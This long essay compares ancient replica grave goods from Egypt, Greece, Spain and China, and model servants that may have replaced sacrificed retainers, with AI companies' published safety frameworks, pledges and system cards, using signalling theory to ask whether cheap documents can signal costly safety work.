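# Replica grave goods and paper safety commitments: can a cheap document pass for costly AI safety work?

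## What are replica grave goods, costly signals and paper safety commitments?

Grave goods are objects, animals or people that mourners place in a tomb with the dead. A replica is a cheaper, smaller or unusable stand-in for a valuable thing. One example is a wooden vase from the tomb of Yuya and Thuya, an Egyptian couple of the fourteenth century BC who were buried in the Valley of the Kings. The vase is number 51055 in *Tomb of Yuaa and Thuiu*, the Cairo Museum's catalogue of the finds. It is about 19 centimetres high and could never have held anything, because it is solid wood, apparently a single piece. Its maker coated it with white plaster, painted on short red strokes to imitate stone, and cut two grooves in the handle to imitate cords. An alabaster vase from the same tomb still held about 100 cubic centimetres of castor oil when the museum's cataloguer examined it.

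The geologist Harrell writes in *Faking it* that stone vessels were costly and scarce, and that Egyptians believed an offering spell, spoken or written, could magically supply the contents of a dummy vessel. So the vase was an imitation but not necessarily a deception, and anyone who picked it up would have noticed that it was solid.

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about safety. Writing that it will test a model for dangerous abilities costs a company a small fraction of what the testing costs. People outside the company can read the document but rarely see the work. Economists and biologists developed signalling theory to explain when an observer can learn something true from a display, and its terms can be used to describe both replica grave goods and safety commitments.

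### Signals and what they cost

A signal is an act or object that a sender produces and a receiver can observe. The receiver uses it to infer a hidden trait of the sender, called the sender's type. In this report, an AI developer's type is either careful or careless. A careful developer, for instance, would hold back a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous. Using only two types is a simplification, since a company may be careful about biological weapons and careless about something else.

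A company sends signals whether it means to or not. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023), a signal is any observable output that carries information about a company or product, including what the company leaves unsaid or visibly fails to do. A press release and a refusal to let auditors in are both signals.

Signals differ in how hard they are to fake, which Rosenstock illustrates with examples from biology. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator jumps high into the air, which a slow or sick gazelle cannot easily do. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have the same colours and are protected too. A signal can also work because it is costly, as long as honest senders can bear the cost. Rosenstock treats cost and difficulty of faking as two ways of looking at the same thing, because either can discourage a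 sender who lacks the trait being signalled.

Cheap talk is at the other end. It is a message that takes no money or effort to send and doesn't commit the sender to anything. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard result that cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides' interests are sufficiently aligned. For example, a friend who names a café to meet at has no reason to name the wrong one. An AI developer shares some interests with the public, since neither wants a catastrophe, but it also gains customers and goodwill from looking careful, whether or not it is.

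"Costly" has a second meaning that matters for promises. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or monetary losses if it backs down. The gazelle bears its cost when it jumps, but a sender under CSET's definition may lose nothing at first and a great deal later. Publishing a safety pledge takes almost no resources, so any force it has as a signal must come from what the sender would lose by breaking it. That loss depends on whether anybody would notice the breach and act on it.

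A promise can also be credible without being true. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper about promises between states, defines a commitment as a pledge about future action and a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the sender will uphold. Credibility in this sense depends on what the receiver believes, so even a careless developer's commitment could be credible.

### The documents

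A paper commitment is a published safety policy, pledge or report considered apart from the work it describes, whether or not that work exists. AI developers publish four main kinds.

The loosest commitment is the voluntary pledge, a short public promise that companies sign, often at a government summit, for an audience of governments, journalists and the public. It is supposed to show that the signatory accepts some responsibility. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish fuller policies. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed and twelve companies had a published policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

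Those fuller policies are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out which model capabilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, according to that November's update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The contents vary. METR found that all twelve companies described safeguards for releasing a model, while nine set capability thresholds and only eight gave conditions under which they would halt development.

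*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) points out that regulators, auditors and the public consult frameworks to learn what a developer has promised. Two jurisdictions have given these frameworks legal weight. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must keep a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further and obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. Because the bill includes "comply with", a large developer in California that ignores its own framework breaks the law, so the framework is no longer pure cheap talk. But the developer still drafts the terms, and vague terms are easy to comply with. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, found that five large developers had published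 fuller frameworks but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, properly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes on a model, usually at release, covering the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Customers, researchers and regulators read it. It is supposed to show that the developer did for this model what its framework requires for models in general. Zhu leaves system cards out of a study of changing frameworks because they report implementation at a single point in time. Nobody can verify a framework on the day it appears, because it is mostly about the future. A system card is mostly about work already done, so somebody with access to the model and the test records could verify it at once, though most readers have neither. Model cards, which are older and simpler, were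 also a poor guide to diligence. Zhu cites a survey of 32,111 of them that showed how unevenly developers filled them in.

The safety case is the most demanding of the four. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer's staff write it, mainly for the executives who decide on release and sometimes for outside reviewers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks commonly require developers to test capabilities before adding safeguards, and afterwards either to analyze the remaining risk or to write a safety case. Engineers in older industries wrote safety cases long before AI developers did, and they worried about empty ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, cites a 2010 study of safety cases for cars and a 2017 study of false assurance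 about safety.

### If-then commitments

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky adds that if Y is not ready, the developer delays release, or even further development, until it is.

In his worked example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person, step by step, until that person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky calls such an ability a tripwire. Y requires the developer to limit the model to settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching, and to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or keep the model.

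To apply the rule, the developer has to find out whether X is true. It cannot run the ideal experiment, which would be to give novices the model and some laboratory equipment and see whether they produce a weapon. Researchers can approximate this experiment with harmless substitutes, but doing so is expensive. In 2024 most developers used much quicker tests, such as biology and chemistry questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions probably cannot do the real task, but doing well does not show that it can. A careful developer therefore leaves a buffer and puts Y in place when the tests suggest that X is close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed.

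The same if-then form can bind a company tightly or loosely. OpenAI's framework, as it stood in 2024, allowed release only of models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and further development only of those that scored "high" or below. Anthropic tied each band of capability to a set of required protections, which it called AI Safety Levels. Google DeepMind also named the capabilities that would trigger a response, but it left the response largely unspecified. Safeguards would be chosen case by case, and the company said it intended to match them to capabilities later.

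An if-then promise takes little effort to publish and doesn't require the promised action until X comes true, so a careless developer can publish the same promise as a careful one. But a developer that means to keep the promise has to prepare before then. Anthropic stated that its security, red-teaming and other teams had needed to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its third safety level in time. Such spending is better evidence that a developer means to keep its promise than the promise itself, although outsiders see less of it.

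Writers and readers can also disagree about what was promised. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The person who led the policy's later redesign wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause alone under some conditions, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this. The main headings of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, are recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, published Risk Reports and governance. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios's *AI companies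 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### The question, and three versions of it

Can a cheap document give a reasonable outsider the belief that expensive safety work would justify? "Cheap" means cheap relative to the work the document describes. The belief is roughly that the developer has looked hard for dangers in its models and will act on what it finds. A reasonable outsider might be a regulator, a large customer or a prospective employee who reads what the developer publishes, knows that every developer gains by looking careful, and can't inspect the work directly. The question is interesting only for outsiders like these, because people who believe every press release are easy to fool and total cynics can't be fooled.

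Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. They concluded that they could not tell from published documents whether the commitments were being put into practice, and added that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal processes. An outsider who relies on these documents could therefore trust a careless developer that writes well or distrust a careful one that writes little.

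Nobody appears to have published a comparison of replica grave goods with AI safety documents. The closest work is Rosenstock's, which applies signalling theory to AI developers but does not discuss tombs. This report uses the comparison as an analytical tool, drawing on separate literatures in archaeology, signalling theory and AI governance. A resemblance between a painted vase and a safety framework is not evidence about any particular company.

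The question changes depending on what work, if any, supports the document. Suppose a developer publishes the sentence "We test every new model for help with biological weapons before release."

In one case, the people who write a safety commitment know that no serious testing will happen and publish it to keep regulators away. This is the most serious charge and the hardest to prove, because it depends on whether they meant to mislead, and Rosenstock argues that outsiders cannot detect intention.

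In another, the writers mean every word, but then the release date moves forward, the testing team gets three days instead of six weeks, and nobody on it has the authority to stop the launch. Sociologists call this gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice decoupling, and it can happen without anyone lying. Rosenstock makes the same point about ethical principles. A statement can honestly report what its writers intend and still be useless as a signal of what the company will do. Zhu discusses decoupling alongside a different mechanism, structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Work in a large organisation is so specialised that people in any one part cannot see how far the whole has drifted from its own rules. Even the executives who signed the policy may not know that their staff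 have stopped following it.

In the third case, the testing takes place, takes months, and changes what the company releases. The sentence costs little to write, but it accurately describes expensive work. However, an outsider would read the same sentence in the other two cases, so a developer that paid for the tests gets no more credit for publishing it than one that did not. One framework can contain all three kinds of sentence, with a tested threshold on one page and a neglected audit promise on the next, so an outsider has to judge each commitment separately.

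## Why did people bury imitations of valuable goods?

The wooden vase from the tomb of Yuya and Thuya was one of many imitations that ancient people put in graves. Between about 3000 and 300 BC, mourners in Egypt, Greece, Spain and China buried copies of things normally made of stone, silver, amber or bronze. Archaeologists and ancient writers have offered four main explanations.

The simplest explanation is thrift. If families used copies because they could not afford the originals, copies should turn up mostly in poor graves. If the aim was deception, the family hoped that onlookers would take the copy for the original, so it should be good enough to fool them from where they stood. A third explanation is ritual sufficiency, meaning that a copy served the dead person as well as the original would have. Such a copy would have to be recognisable but wouldn't need to fool anyone. And if mourners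 wanted to separate the dead from the living, they would choose things that no living person could use, even when they could afford better. A family may have had several of these reasons at once.

### The copies and where they lay

Harrell, the geologist who studied Egypt's painted vessels, traces the practice back to about 3100 BC, when painters began to imitate travertine, the banded pale stone often called Egyptian alabaster, in a single colour. By the New Kingdom, roughly 1550 to 1070 BC, they used several colours and mostly imitated five stones: travertine, a red-and-white limestone breccia, granodiorite, serpentinite and granite. Harrell judges their travertine fairly faithful, with wavy red and dark yellow lines on a white or pale yellow ground. The other stones are cruder. Real breccia has angular pebbles in a reddish matrix, but the painters made the pebbles round. They painted granodiorite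 in black and white, although Egyptians more often used varieties that also had other colours. Harrell thinks two colours were easier to paint and people would still have recognised the rock.

Many of these vessels were clay pots that could hold oil or ointment. One, the Brooklyn Museum's *Inscribed Funerary Vessel Painted to Imitate Stone*, is about 20 centimetres high, dates from between 1479 and 1279 BC and reportedly comes from Thebes. Others were dummies like the wooden vase. Yuya and Thuya had 27 of these, made of wood and terracotta and painted to look like alabaster, breccia, a speckled black-and-white stone and coloured glass. Another find from their tomb, the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Shabti Box of Yuya*, is dated to about 1386 to 1347 BC.

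Jess Evans, a student who worked on the Egyptian pottery collection at Swansea University, lists other dummies made of solid limestone. Four come from tomb KV 42 in the Valley of the Kings and carry the names of the royal nurse Senetnay and her husband Sennefer. Another four come from the Theban tomb of Huy, possibly a sculptor, and have lids with the heads of a calf, a frog, an ox and the god Bes. These dummies were real stone, and their maker saved only the work of hollowing them out.

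In Greece, the copies were clay cups and bowls covered in tin. Arthur Evans, the excavator of Knossos, had noticed a poorly fixed black coating on cups from tombs there and guessed that their makers wanted them to look like metal for a funeral. Immerwahr (1966), in *The Use of Tin on Mycenaean Vases*, identified the coating as the remains of bright tinfoil. She studied twelve vases from a chamber tomb in Athens dating to the second quarter of the fourteenth century BC: six stemmed drinking cups, five shallow bowls and a ewer. The clay was mostly unfinished, and a thin blackish layer covered the open vessels inside and out, though often not under the foot. A chemist, Marie Farnsworth, analysed samples from ten of the vases and found tin oxide in every one.

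Every tinned vase Immerwahr listed came from a tomb, and almost all dated from the late fifteenth to the mid-fourteenth century BC. At Dendra, in southern Greece, five lay in the same shaft as silver vessels of the same shapes. Pantelidou (1971), in *Επικασσιτερωμένα αγγεία εξ Αθηνών* ("Tinned vessels from Athens"), added twenty more from two robbed graves in Athens.

The imitation amber is much rarer, with six beads from two sites in Spain. Odriozola, Garrido Cordero and colleagues (2019), in *Amber imitation?*, analysed two from La Molina, an artificial burial cave in the province of Seville, and four from Cova del Gegant, a sea cave south of Barcelona. The burial layer at Cova del Gegant dates from 1600 to 1400 BC. La Molina dates from the early third millennium BC, before the Bronze Age in Spain, though the excavators could date it only by comparing its contents with other finds. Infrared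 analysis detected compounds that form as tree resin ages, and the resin was most probably pine. It coated seashell cores at Cova del Gegant and what were probably seeds at La Molina. Amber is fossil tree resin, so the makers had covered common local materials with a fresh form of the substance they were imitating.

Chinese mingqi, or spirit utensils, imitated the vessels that families used in rituals for their ancestors. Falkenhausen, in *Chinese Society in the Age of Confucius*, finds them in small numbers before and during the Western Zhou period, which ended in 771 BC. Miniature clay vessels date back to the Neolithic. In the centuries after 771, the bronze vessels in tombs were often tiny, carelessly made or unusable, and clay imitations eventually became the norm. By about 400 BC, mingqi were in use almost everywhere that shared Zhou culture, and making them was a major industry around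 the capitals. The Chinese evidence is the richest of the four, but most of it is comparatively late. The year 400 BC is nearly a thousand years after Yuya and Thuya, and some seven centuries after the Bronze Age ended in Egypt and Greece.

### Were the families too poor for the originals?

Some people probably buried imitations because they could not afford usable vessels. Falkenhausen thinks the earliest mingqi (replica grave goods) included such stand-ins, although some families may have chosen them to show that they were virtuously frugal. Later, when mingqi were common, descendants outside the highest elite were apparently either unable to give the dead a full set of precious vessels or unwilling to, even though they had the money.

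Poverty cannot explain the imitations in the richest tombs. Yuya and Thuya, whose daughter Queen Tiye was the wife of Amenhotep III, had gilded coffins, a chariot and several real alabaster vases, one inscribed with the names of the king and queen. Jess Evans points out that many dummies come from elite tombs, whereas almost all of them should come from lower-class tombs if they were simply a cheap alternative.

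Tomb 16 at Yan Xiadu, the lower capital of the state of Yan in what is now Hebei, is even harder to explain by a lack of money. Sometime between the mid-fifth and early fourth centuries BC, its builders buried a member of Yan's royal family under a large mound with hundreds of clay mingqi vessels and bells. The potters imitated vessels from several periods, some of them centuries out of date, and added shapes that match no original known to archaeologists. One basin has patterns in three different period styles. Falkenhausen doubts they could have done this without a collection of ancient bronzes to look at, presumably in the family's ancestral temple. He also thinks the tomb once held a set of real bronzes, which robbers took before archaeologists arrived. If so, the family buried the clay vessels in addition to bronzes, not as substitutes for them.

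Greek mourners also put tinned vases in wealthy tombs. The man in the Athenian tomb with the twelve vases was buried with a bronze rapier and a short sword, both with gold rivets in the hilt, along with ivory ornaments and 38 rosettes of gold foil. Of the 41 Mycenaean tombs and graves from the same excavations, only two contained tinned vases, and those two were by far the wealthiest. Tin was relatively scarce, and Immerwahr argues that it carried considerable prestige of its own, even though a tinned cup cost less than a silver one.

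However, rich people also economise. In Egypt, furnishing a burial with wooden vessels would have cost far less than using stone ones. In Spain, amber may have been hard to get. The people at La Molina had ivory, cinnabar (a red mercury mineral) and rock crystal arrowheads, but no amber. Two other tombs, Montelirio near Seville and Anta Grande do Zambujeiro in Portugal, held nearly 90 per cent of the known amber from third-millennium Iberia. Odriozola and colleagues suggest that the people at La Molina either could not match what others would give for amber or belonged to exchange networks that had none.

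Cost and scarcity can therefore explain why a well-off family used copies for part of a burial. They don't explain as well why people buried copies of things that nobody was making. According to Harrell, New Kingdom Egyptians apparently did not carve vessels from granite or granodiorite, although they used both stones for other objects. Potters nevertheless painted clay vessels to look like these stones. Because there were no such stone vessels to buy, their price cannot explain why a family buried the painted ones.

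### Which copies could have fooled a mourner?

The Spanish beads could have fooled mourners. At Cova del Gegant, four resin-coated shell beads lay with two real Sicilian amber beads of very similar size and shape, and Odriozola and colleagues see no apparent difference between the two kinds by eye. Each coated bead weighs less than a quarter of a gram, so a mourner would hardly have noticed that shell is heavier than amber. The researchers warn that even archaeologists may be counting resin as amber when they identify it without chemical analysis.

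It is less clear who was fooling whom. Odriozola and colleagues suggest that traders who had run short of amber may have made the coated beads and cheated their customers, in which case the family was deceived along with everyone else at the funeral. Another possibility is that the two amber beads came from older burials, and that local people made the coated ones to increase the number on display. The first explanation is plausible only if amber was scarce. *The earliest Baltic amber in Western Europe* reports that amber almost vanished from most of Iberia until the end of the Bronze Age, but that the north-east, where Cova del Gegant is, was an exception. The general decline is therefore weak evidence of a shortage at the cave, though there may still have been one.

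Clay cups covered in tin foil might have passed for silver at a distance, but a mourner who picked one up would often have seen bare clay under the foot. Some tinned shapes, such as the squat oil jar called an alabastron, have no known metal counterpart. Pantelidou thought it obvious that the foil imitated silverware, but Immerwahr had already concluded that the aim was less to deceive people than to dress up plain clay for a funeral.

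Aulsebrook (2018), in *Chicken or Egg?*, doubts that tinned cups were substitutes for silver. Closer study has shown that tinned vessels resemble silver ones less than scholars used to think, in their range of forms, details of shape and even colour. Aulsebrook examined silver vessels from a tomb at Kokla, in southern Greece, which earlier writers had treated as the kind that tinned pottery copied. The influence may have run the other way. The owners of the Kokla silver may have wanted to do what other people did with tinned cups, but in a material that showed their higher rank. On this view, a tinned cup was an improved pot rather than an inferior silver cup, and people at the funeral did not need to mistake it for silver.

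In Egypt, a clay pot painted to look like travertine might have passed for stone from across a room. Painted imitations of breccia and granodiorite would not have convinced anyone who knew the rocks. The limestone dummies were more convincing because they were real stone, and only someone who tried to open or fill one would have discovered that it was solid.

Chinese mingqi were plainly copies, and the families who buried them did not mean guests to mistake them for the real thing. Many were too small to use. Most were clay where the original was bronze, and a clay bell does not ring like a bronze one. Even the elaborate vessels in Tomb 16 look slightly distorted beside the bronzes they imitate.

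### Copies that did the original's work

Ritual sufficiency has its best support in Egypt. Egyptians believed that an offering spell could supply a vessel's contents, so a dummy vessel did not need to be hollow, and a picture could even take its place. An offering scene in the tomb of Djehuty at Thebes includes vessels of breccia and granodiorite, and Harrell writes that such pictures, including the vessels' contents, were supposed to become real in the afterlife. A picture on a wall can't hold oil or be mistaken for a real vessel, but it does identify what the dead person should receive.

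The same belief would explain the granite pots. Harrell's preferred explanation for most of the imitated stones is their colour. Red stood for blood and the reborn sun, black for fertile soil and green for thriving plants, and paint could give a pot the same colour as stone. But he allows that each stone may instead have indicated a particular sacred oil, or that people may simply have found some stones attractive or prestigious.

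The idea that a replica was enough does not explain why the same tombs also held real goods. If a spell could fill a wooden vase, Yuya and Thuya did not need real oil in an alabaster one. Perhaps the family did not rely on magic alone, or perhaps the alabaster was for people to see at the funeral and the dummies were for the afterlife.

Chinese writers of the Warring States period, in the fifth to third centuries BC, had a related idea that involved less magic. Most of them, including the most devout followers of Confucius, agreed that the dead either did not notice the difference between precious vessels and cheap imitations or did not care. As Falkenhausen describes them, Confucius and his disciples valued sincere and correct ritual more than material display, so a cheap vessel was good enough.

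### Vessels unfit for the living

Other Chinese passages treat the defects as the purpose. In the *Li ji*, a collection of texts on ritual, Confucius says that treating the dead as dead would be inhuman and treating them as living would be unwise. Mourners should therefore give them things that fall short of use: bamboo vessels unfit for service, earthenware that nobody can wash in, lutes with unevenly tuned strings, pipes that are complete but out of tune, and bells with no stand to hang from. Leaving a lute out of tune saves almost no money, so thrift cannot be the reason. By giving a flawed lute, the family shows that it still cares for the owner while acknowledging that the owner is dead. Another passage in the collection warns that people who buried the vessels of the living might go on to bury living people as well.

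The chapter on ritual in the *Xunzi*, a text named after a philosopher of the third century BC, also uses the word mingqi for vessels made for spirits. In the burial it describes, the mourners bury the carriage but lead the horses home, to show that nobody will drive the carriage. According to Falkenhausen, mingqi did not originally mean low-quality substitutes, and an earlier text uses the word for vessels that symbolised their owners' spiritual virtue.

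Falkenhausen is wary of taking any of these passages as an account of how the practice began, because mingqi were so familiar by then that the writers may have been finding reasons for a habit whose origin nobody remembered. He relies more on the objects. Hoards of the bronzes that the living used in ancestral temples at the end of Western Zhou contain largely the same kinds of vessels as tombs of that time, of similar size and workmanship. By the mid-fifth century BC, families were furnishing most tombs with things that they probably did not use in temples. He suspects that the main purpose was to mark the dead as categorically different from the living. But archaeologists have found no comparable temple hoards from the later period, so the evidence for what families used in temples then is indirect.

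Some grave goods fit poorly with the idea that the dead needed different things from the living. Rulers were still buried with splendid, usable vessels. The tomb of Marquis Yi of Zeng, from shortly after 433 BC, held full sets of ceremonial equipment and the instruments for a whole ritual orchestra. Tombs with mingqi also contained mirrors, lamps, belt hooks and lacquer cups made for ordinary use. The wish to separate the dead seems to have applied to ritual vessels more than to other possessions, and high rank could override it. Falkenhausen also notes that cheap materials let families represent an entire world underground, which would have been impossible with real objects because of their price and size.

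The *Lüshi chunqiu*, a compendium of the third century BC, contains a more practical argument. *Do Not Serve the Dead as You Serve the Living* (Riegel 2015) traces a long dispute over frugal and lavish burial back to the philosopher Mozi, who had attacked ritual, and places two chapters of the compendium on the side of moderation. In one of them, *Jie Sang* (translation at the Chinese Text Project), burial means concealment. Children cannot bear to throw a parent's body into a ditch, and the best thing they can do for the dead is to make sure nobody disturbs them. Robbers will soon find a lavish tomb and leave its owner destitute for ever. Using mingqi was therefore the filial thing to do, according to Falkenhausen's summary of the argument.

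Robbers seem to have had little interest in copies. If Falkenhausen is right about Tomb 16, they took the bronzes and left hundreds of clay vessels, and the two robbed graves in Athens still contained their twenty tinned vases. But copies can keep robbers out only if the robbers know what is in the tomb, and a convincing imitation would attract them as much as the original. A family that buried mingqi for safety therefore had good reason to choose ones that looked worthless and to let other people see them.

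## Did model servants replace sacrificed ones?

Some tombs held people, or images of people, as well as vessels. Archaeologists use the term retainer sacrifice for killing servants, guards or consorts to accompany a dead superior. In the usual story, early rulers had attendants killed and buried with them, and later generations buried wood or clay figures instead. Google Arts & Culture's *Tomb Figurines in Human Form* says that by the Han dynasty, which began in 206 BC, people in China had stopped killing attendants for the tomb and buried clay models in their place. For Egypt, the Penn Museum's *Archaeologists Discover Evidence that Courtiers Were Sacrificed to Accompany Early Egyptian Kings* (2004) describes the worker figures that became common after about 1650 BC as an echo of killings more than a thousand years earlier.

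If model servants did replace sacrificed ones, this is the clearest ancient case of a society accepting models in place of human lives. We should then find that the figures appear at about the time the killing stopped, in the tombs of the same kinds of people, and do the same jobs as the servants who had been killed.

### The graves around the kings at Abydos

The kings of Egypt's First Dynasty, about 2950 to 2775 BC, had their tombs at Abydos in the south of the country. At least the earlier ones also built a funerary enclosure, a large walled space for rituals, about a mile away. Small subsidiary graves surround both the tombs and the enclosures. *Kill Thy Neighbor* (Campbell 2019), a dissertation on human sacrifice in Egypt, lists 47 of these graves for the first king, Aha, 587 for his successor, Djer, 328 for the next king, Djet, and 26 for Qa'a, at the end of the dynasty. Her figures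 for eight rulers add up to about 1,375. In *Graves Subsidiary to the Royal Tombs of Dynasty I at Abydos*, the Egyptologist George Reisner counted 825 around the tombs alone, most of them compartments in long brick-lined trenches.

Some of the dead had jewellery, tools such as chisels and paintbrushes, or gravestones with their names. Most scholars think they were courtiers, officials and other members of the royal household, not slaves.

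The older argument that these people were sacrificed depends on how their graves were covered. At Djer's enclosure, according to the Penn Museum, builders roofed all the adjoining graves in one continuous operation. At Aha's enclosure the graves were separate, but a single mud-plaster floor covered them all. Egyptians could not yet preserve a body for long, so the excavators concluded that the people underneath had died together, probably at the time of the king's funeral.

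Campbell is more cautious about the roofs. Reisner pointed out that workers could have covered the graves around the enclosures four or five at a time, and in such a dry climate a wrapped body might have lasted until there were enough others to bury with it. Campbell finds the architectural evidence most convincing at the tombs of three late kings, Anedjib, Semerkhet and Qa'a, where the structure over the royal burial also covered the subsidiary graves. Unless somebody had stored the bodies for years, those people died at about the same time as their king.

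Campbell also examined the remains of 49 people from the enclosures of Djer, Djet and Queen Meret-Neith. Flinders Petrie, who dug the graves in the 1920s, had reported no injuries and kept only the skulls. Campbell found that a blunt blow had injured 26 of the 49, and that in 21 of those cases the blow came at, or possibly at, the time of death. Three men from Djer's enclosure had wounds from a sharp weapon that could have killed them. All 49 were adults and about 70 per cent were men, so this was not an ordinary cemetery population. The timing of some injuries is uncertain because decay and the wax that earlier workers put on some skulls can hide the signs that date a fracture. Some killings may also have gone undetected, because a cut throat or a stab in the stomach might leave no mark on a skull.

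There is less evidence for the more lurid claims. Petrie thought that some people were buried alive, because they lay in strange positions. Campbell thinks it more likely that the burial party forced bodies into coffins and graves that were too short. The suggestion that Aha's retainers were strangled relies on their stained teeth. Campbell answers that pink teeth are not a reliable sign of strangling, and that in one modern murder case the colour faded after about a year in storage. Thirty-six chambers near Aha's tomb contained young men and several pet lions. The men's youth has made people suspect sacrifice, but ANE Today (2018) reports that the bones are too poorly preserved to settle it.

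A newer excavation has weakened the case for sacrifice at the tomb of Meret-Neith, which has 41 graves for courtiers and servants. The team re-excavating the tomb, led from the University of Vienna, found that builders worked on the complex in several phases over a relatively long period. The team thinks this "radically challenges" the idea of ritual sacrifice in the First Dynasty. It had finished excavating 27 of the 41 graves by the time of Köhler and colleagues' *A Preliminary Report of New Archaeological Fieldwork*.

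The finding makes it harder to believe that every subsidiary grave at Abydos was part of one quick operation, but it dates the building work, not the deaths. Workers could have prepared graves over several years and still filled them on one day. The University of Vienna's *The Tomb of the 1st Dynasty Queen Meret-Neith at Abydos* takes its example of building in stages from the queen's own storerooms, where builders added most of the partition walls after the main ones. Campbell had already classed this tomb as uncertain, and the injured skulls came from graves at the enclosures, a mile away. First Dynasty kings or their heirs therefore probably had some retainers killed, though nobody can say what share of the 1,375 graves held victims.

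### A long wait for the figures

The early kings of the Second Dynasty kept building tombs and enclosures at Abydos, but without the rows of retainer graves. Campbell writes that the reason is unknown. The number of these graves had already fallen a long way since Djer's reign.

Servant figures did not replace the sacrificed servants. The first plausible candidates are limestone statues of one person milling grain, butchering an animal or playing a harp. Whitehead's *Wooden Funerary Models* dates the earliest to the late Fourth Dynasty, around 2500 BC. Wooden models of groups of workers replaced the statues during the reign of Pepi II, which began in about 2246 BC, and went out of use by about 1840 BC. Shabtis, the small worker figures that gave Yuya's shabti box its name, became common only after about 1650 BC. After the end of the First Dynasty, it took nearly three centuries for the statues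 to appear, more than five for the wooden models to appear and about eleven for shabtis to become common.

Egyptians had already thought of burying models by about the time of Meret-Neith. The archaeologist Walter Emery found model boats in subsidiary graves from that period at Saqqara, near the capital.

In later centuries, courtiers' tombs, rather than replicas, took the place of the killings. Courtiers built their tombs around the king's and were buried there when they died. They probably hoped that being near him would help them in the afterlife, and a tomb there was also a mark of favour. The king still had a court of real officials around him, without anyone being killed to provide it.

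The figures also belonged to different people from those who had servants killed for their burials. The evidence for killing comes from royal monuments, whereas the owners of wooden models included a physician called Neferi, who had models of a granary, a baker, a brewery, two offering bearers and two boats, and a local governor, Djehutynakht, who had 58 model boats. One stone figure from Giza, a woman grinding grain, is identified as Nebetempet and her father is also named, so she was not just an anonymous servant. Shabtis fit the idea of replacing sacrificed servants even less well, because they stood in for their owners. In spell 6 of the *Book of the Dead*, which Egyptians often wrote on shabtis, the figure must answer when its owner is called up for labour in the next world.

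Egyptologists have long interpreted wooden models as substitutes for pictures. On the traditional view, a model brewery duplicated the brewery scene on a tomb wall and could come to life to work for the dead. Whitehead describes several recent challenges to this view. Georgia Barker argues that models had a separate role in provisioning the dead, because visitors could see the wall scenes in a chapel but only the dead person had access to the models. Rune Nyord thinks the models represented the real people who worked on the estates and in the cult that supplied offerings, and kept the dead connected to them. He denies that the models were magical substitutes. Camilla Di Biase-Dyson finds the word "model" too narrow for what the objects did and treats them as tools for communicating and forming ideas. Monika Zöller-Engelhardt, by contrast, keeps magical provisioning as one possible purpose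 among others. As Whitehead presents them, none of these scholars proposes that the models replaced sacrificed servants.

### In China, victims and figures overlapped

The South China Morning Post's *Before burnt paper offerings, Chinese buried ceramic figures with their dead* is right that tombs of the Shang dynasty, about 1600 to 1050 BC, contain human sacrifices. Campbell mentions Shang China, along with Mesopotamia, as a place where retainers often lay in the same burial structure as their ruler. The article is wrong that these sacrifices stopped under the Zhou, about 1050 to 256 BC. According to the article, people buried clay miniatures, including servants, from the Han onwards.

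Marquis Yi of Zeng, the ruler with the ritual orchestra, was buried about six centuries after the Shang fell. His builders laid out the tomb's four chambers like the parts of a palace: private apartments, a ceremonial court, an armoury and a harem. Falkenhausen counts 23 young female victims in the apartments and the harem, and 13 coffins in the harem. The marquis's inner coffin is painted with a door, a window and rows of guards with dagger-axes.

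The people who planned this funeral used painted images of guards in the tomb, but still had women killed and buried there. However, the guards have demonic faces, and Falkenhausen takes them for supernatural protectors, so they may never have represented human soldiers.

Falkenhausen also calls this tomb perhaps the earliest clear attempt to recreate a dead person's living surroundings underground. Other tombs of the Warring States period had clay and wooden servants to wait on the owner, and he compares such tombs to dollhouses. This is the best evidence for substitution in either country. The household in Marquis Yi's tomb included women who had been killed, and in later tombs figurines could make up the household. But Falkenhausen also notes that the ancient Chinese had a separate word for figurines, *yong*, and did not count them among mingqi such as imitation vessels.

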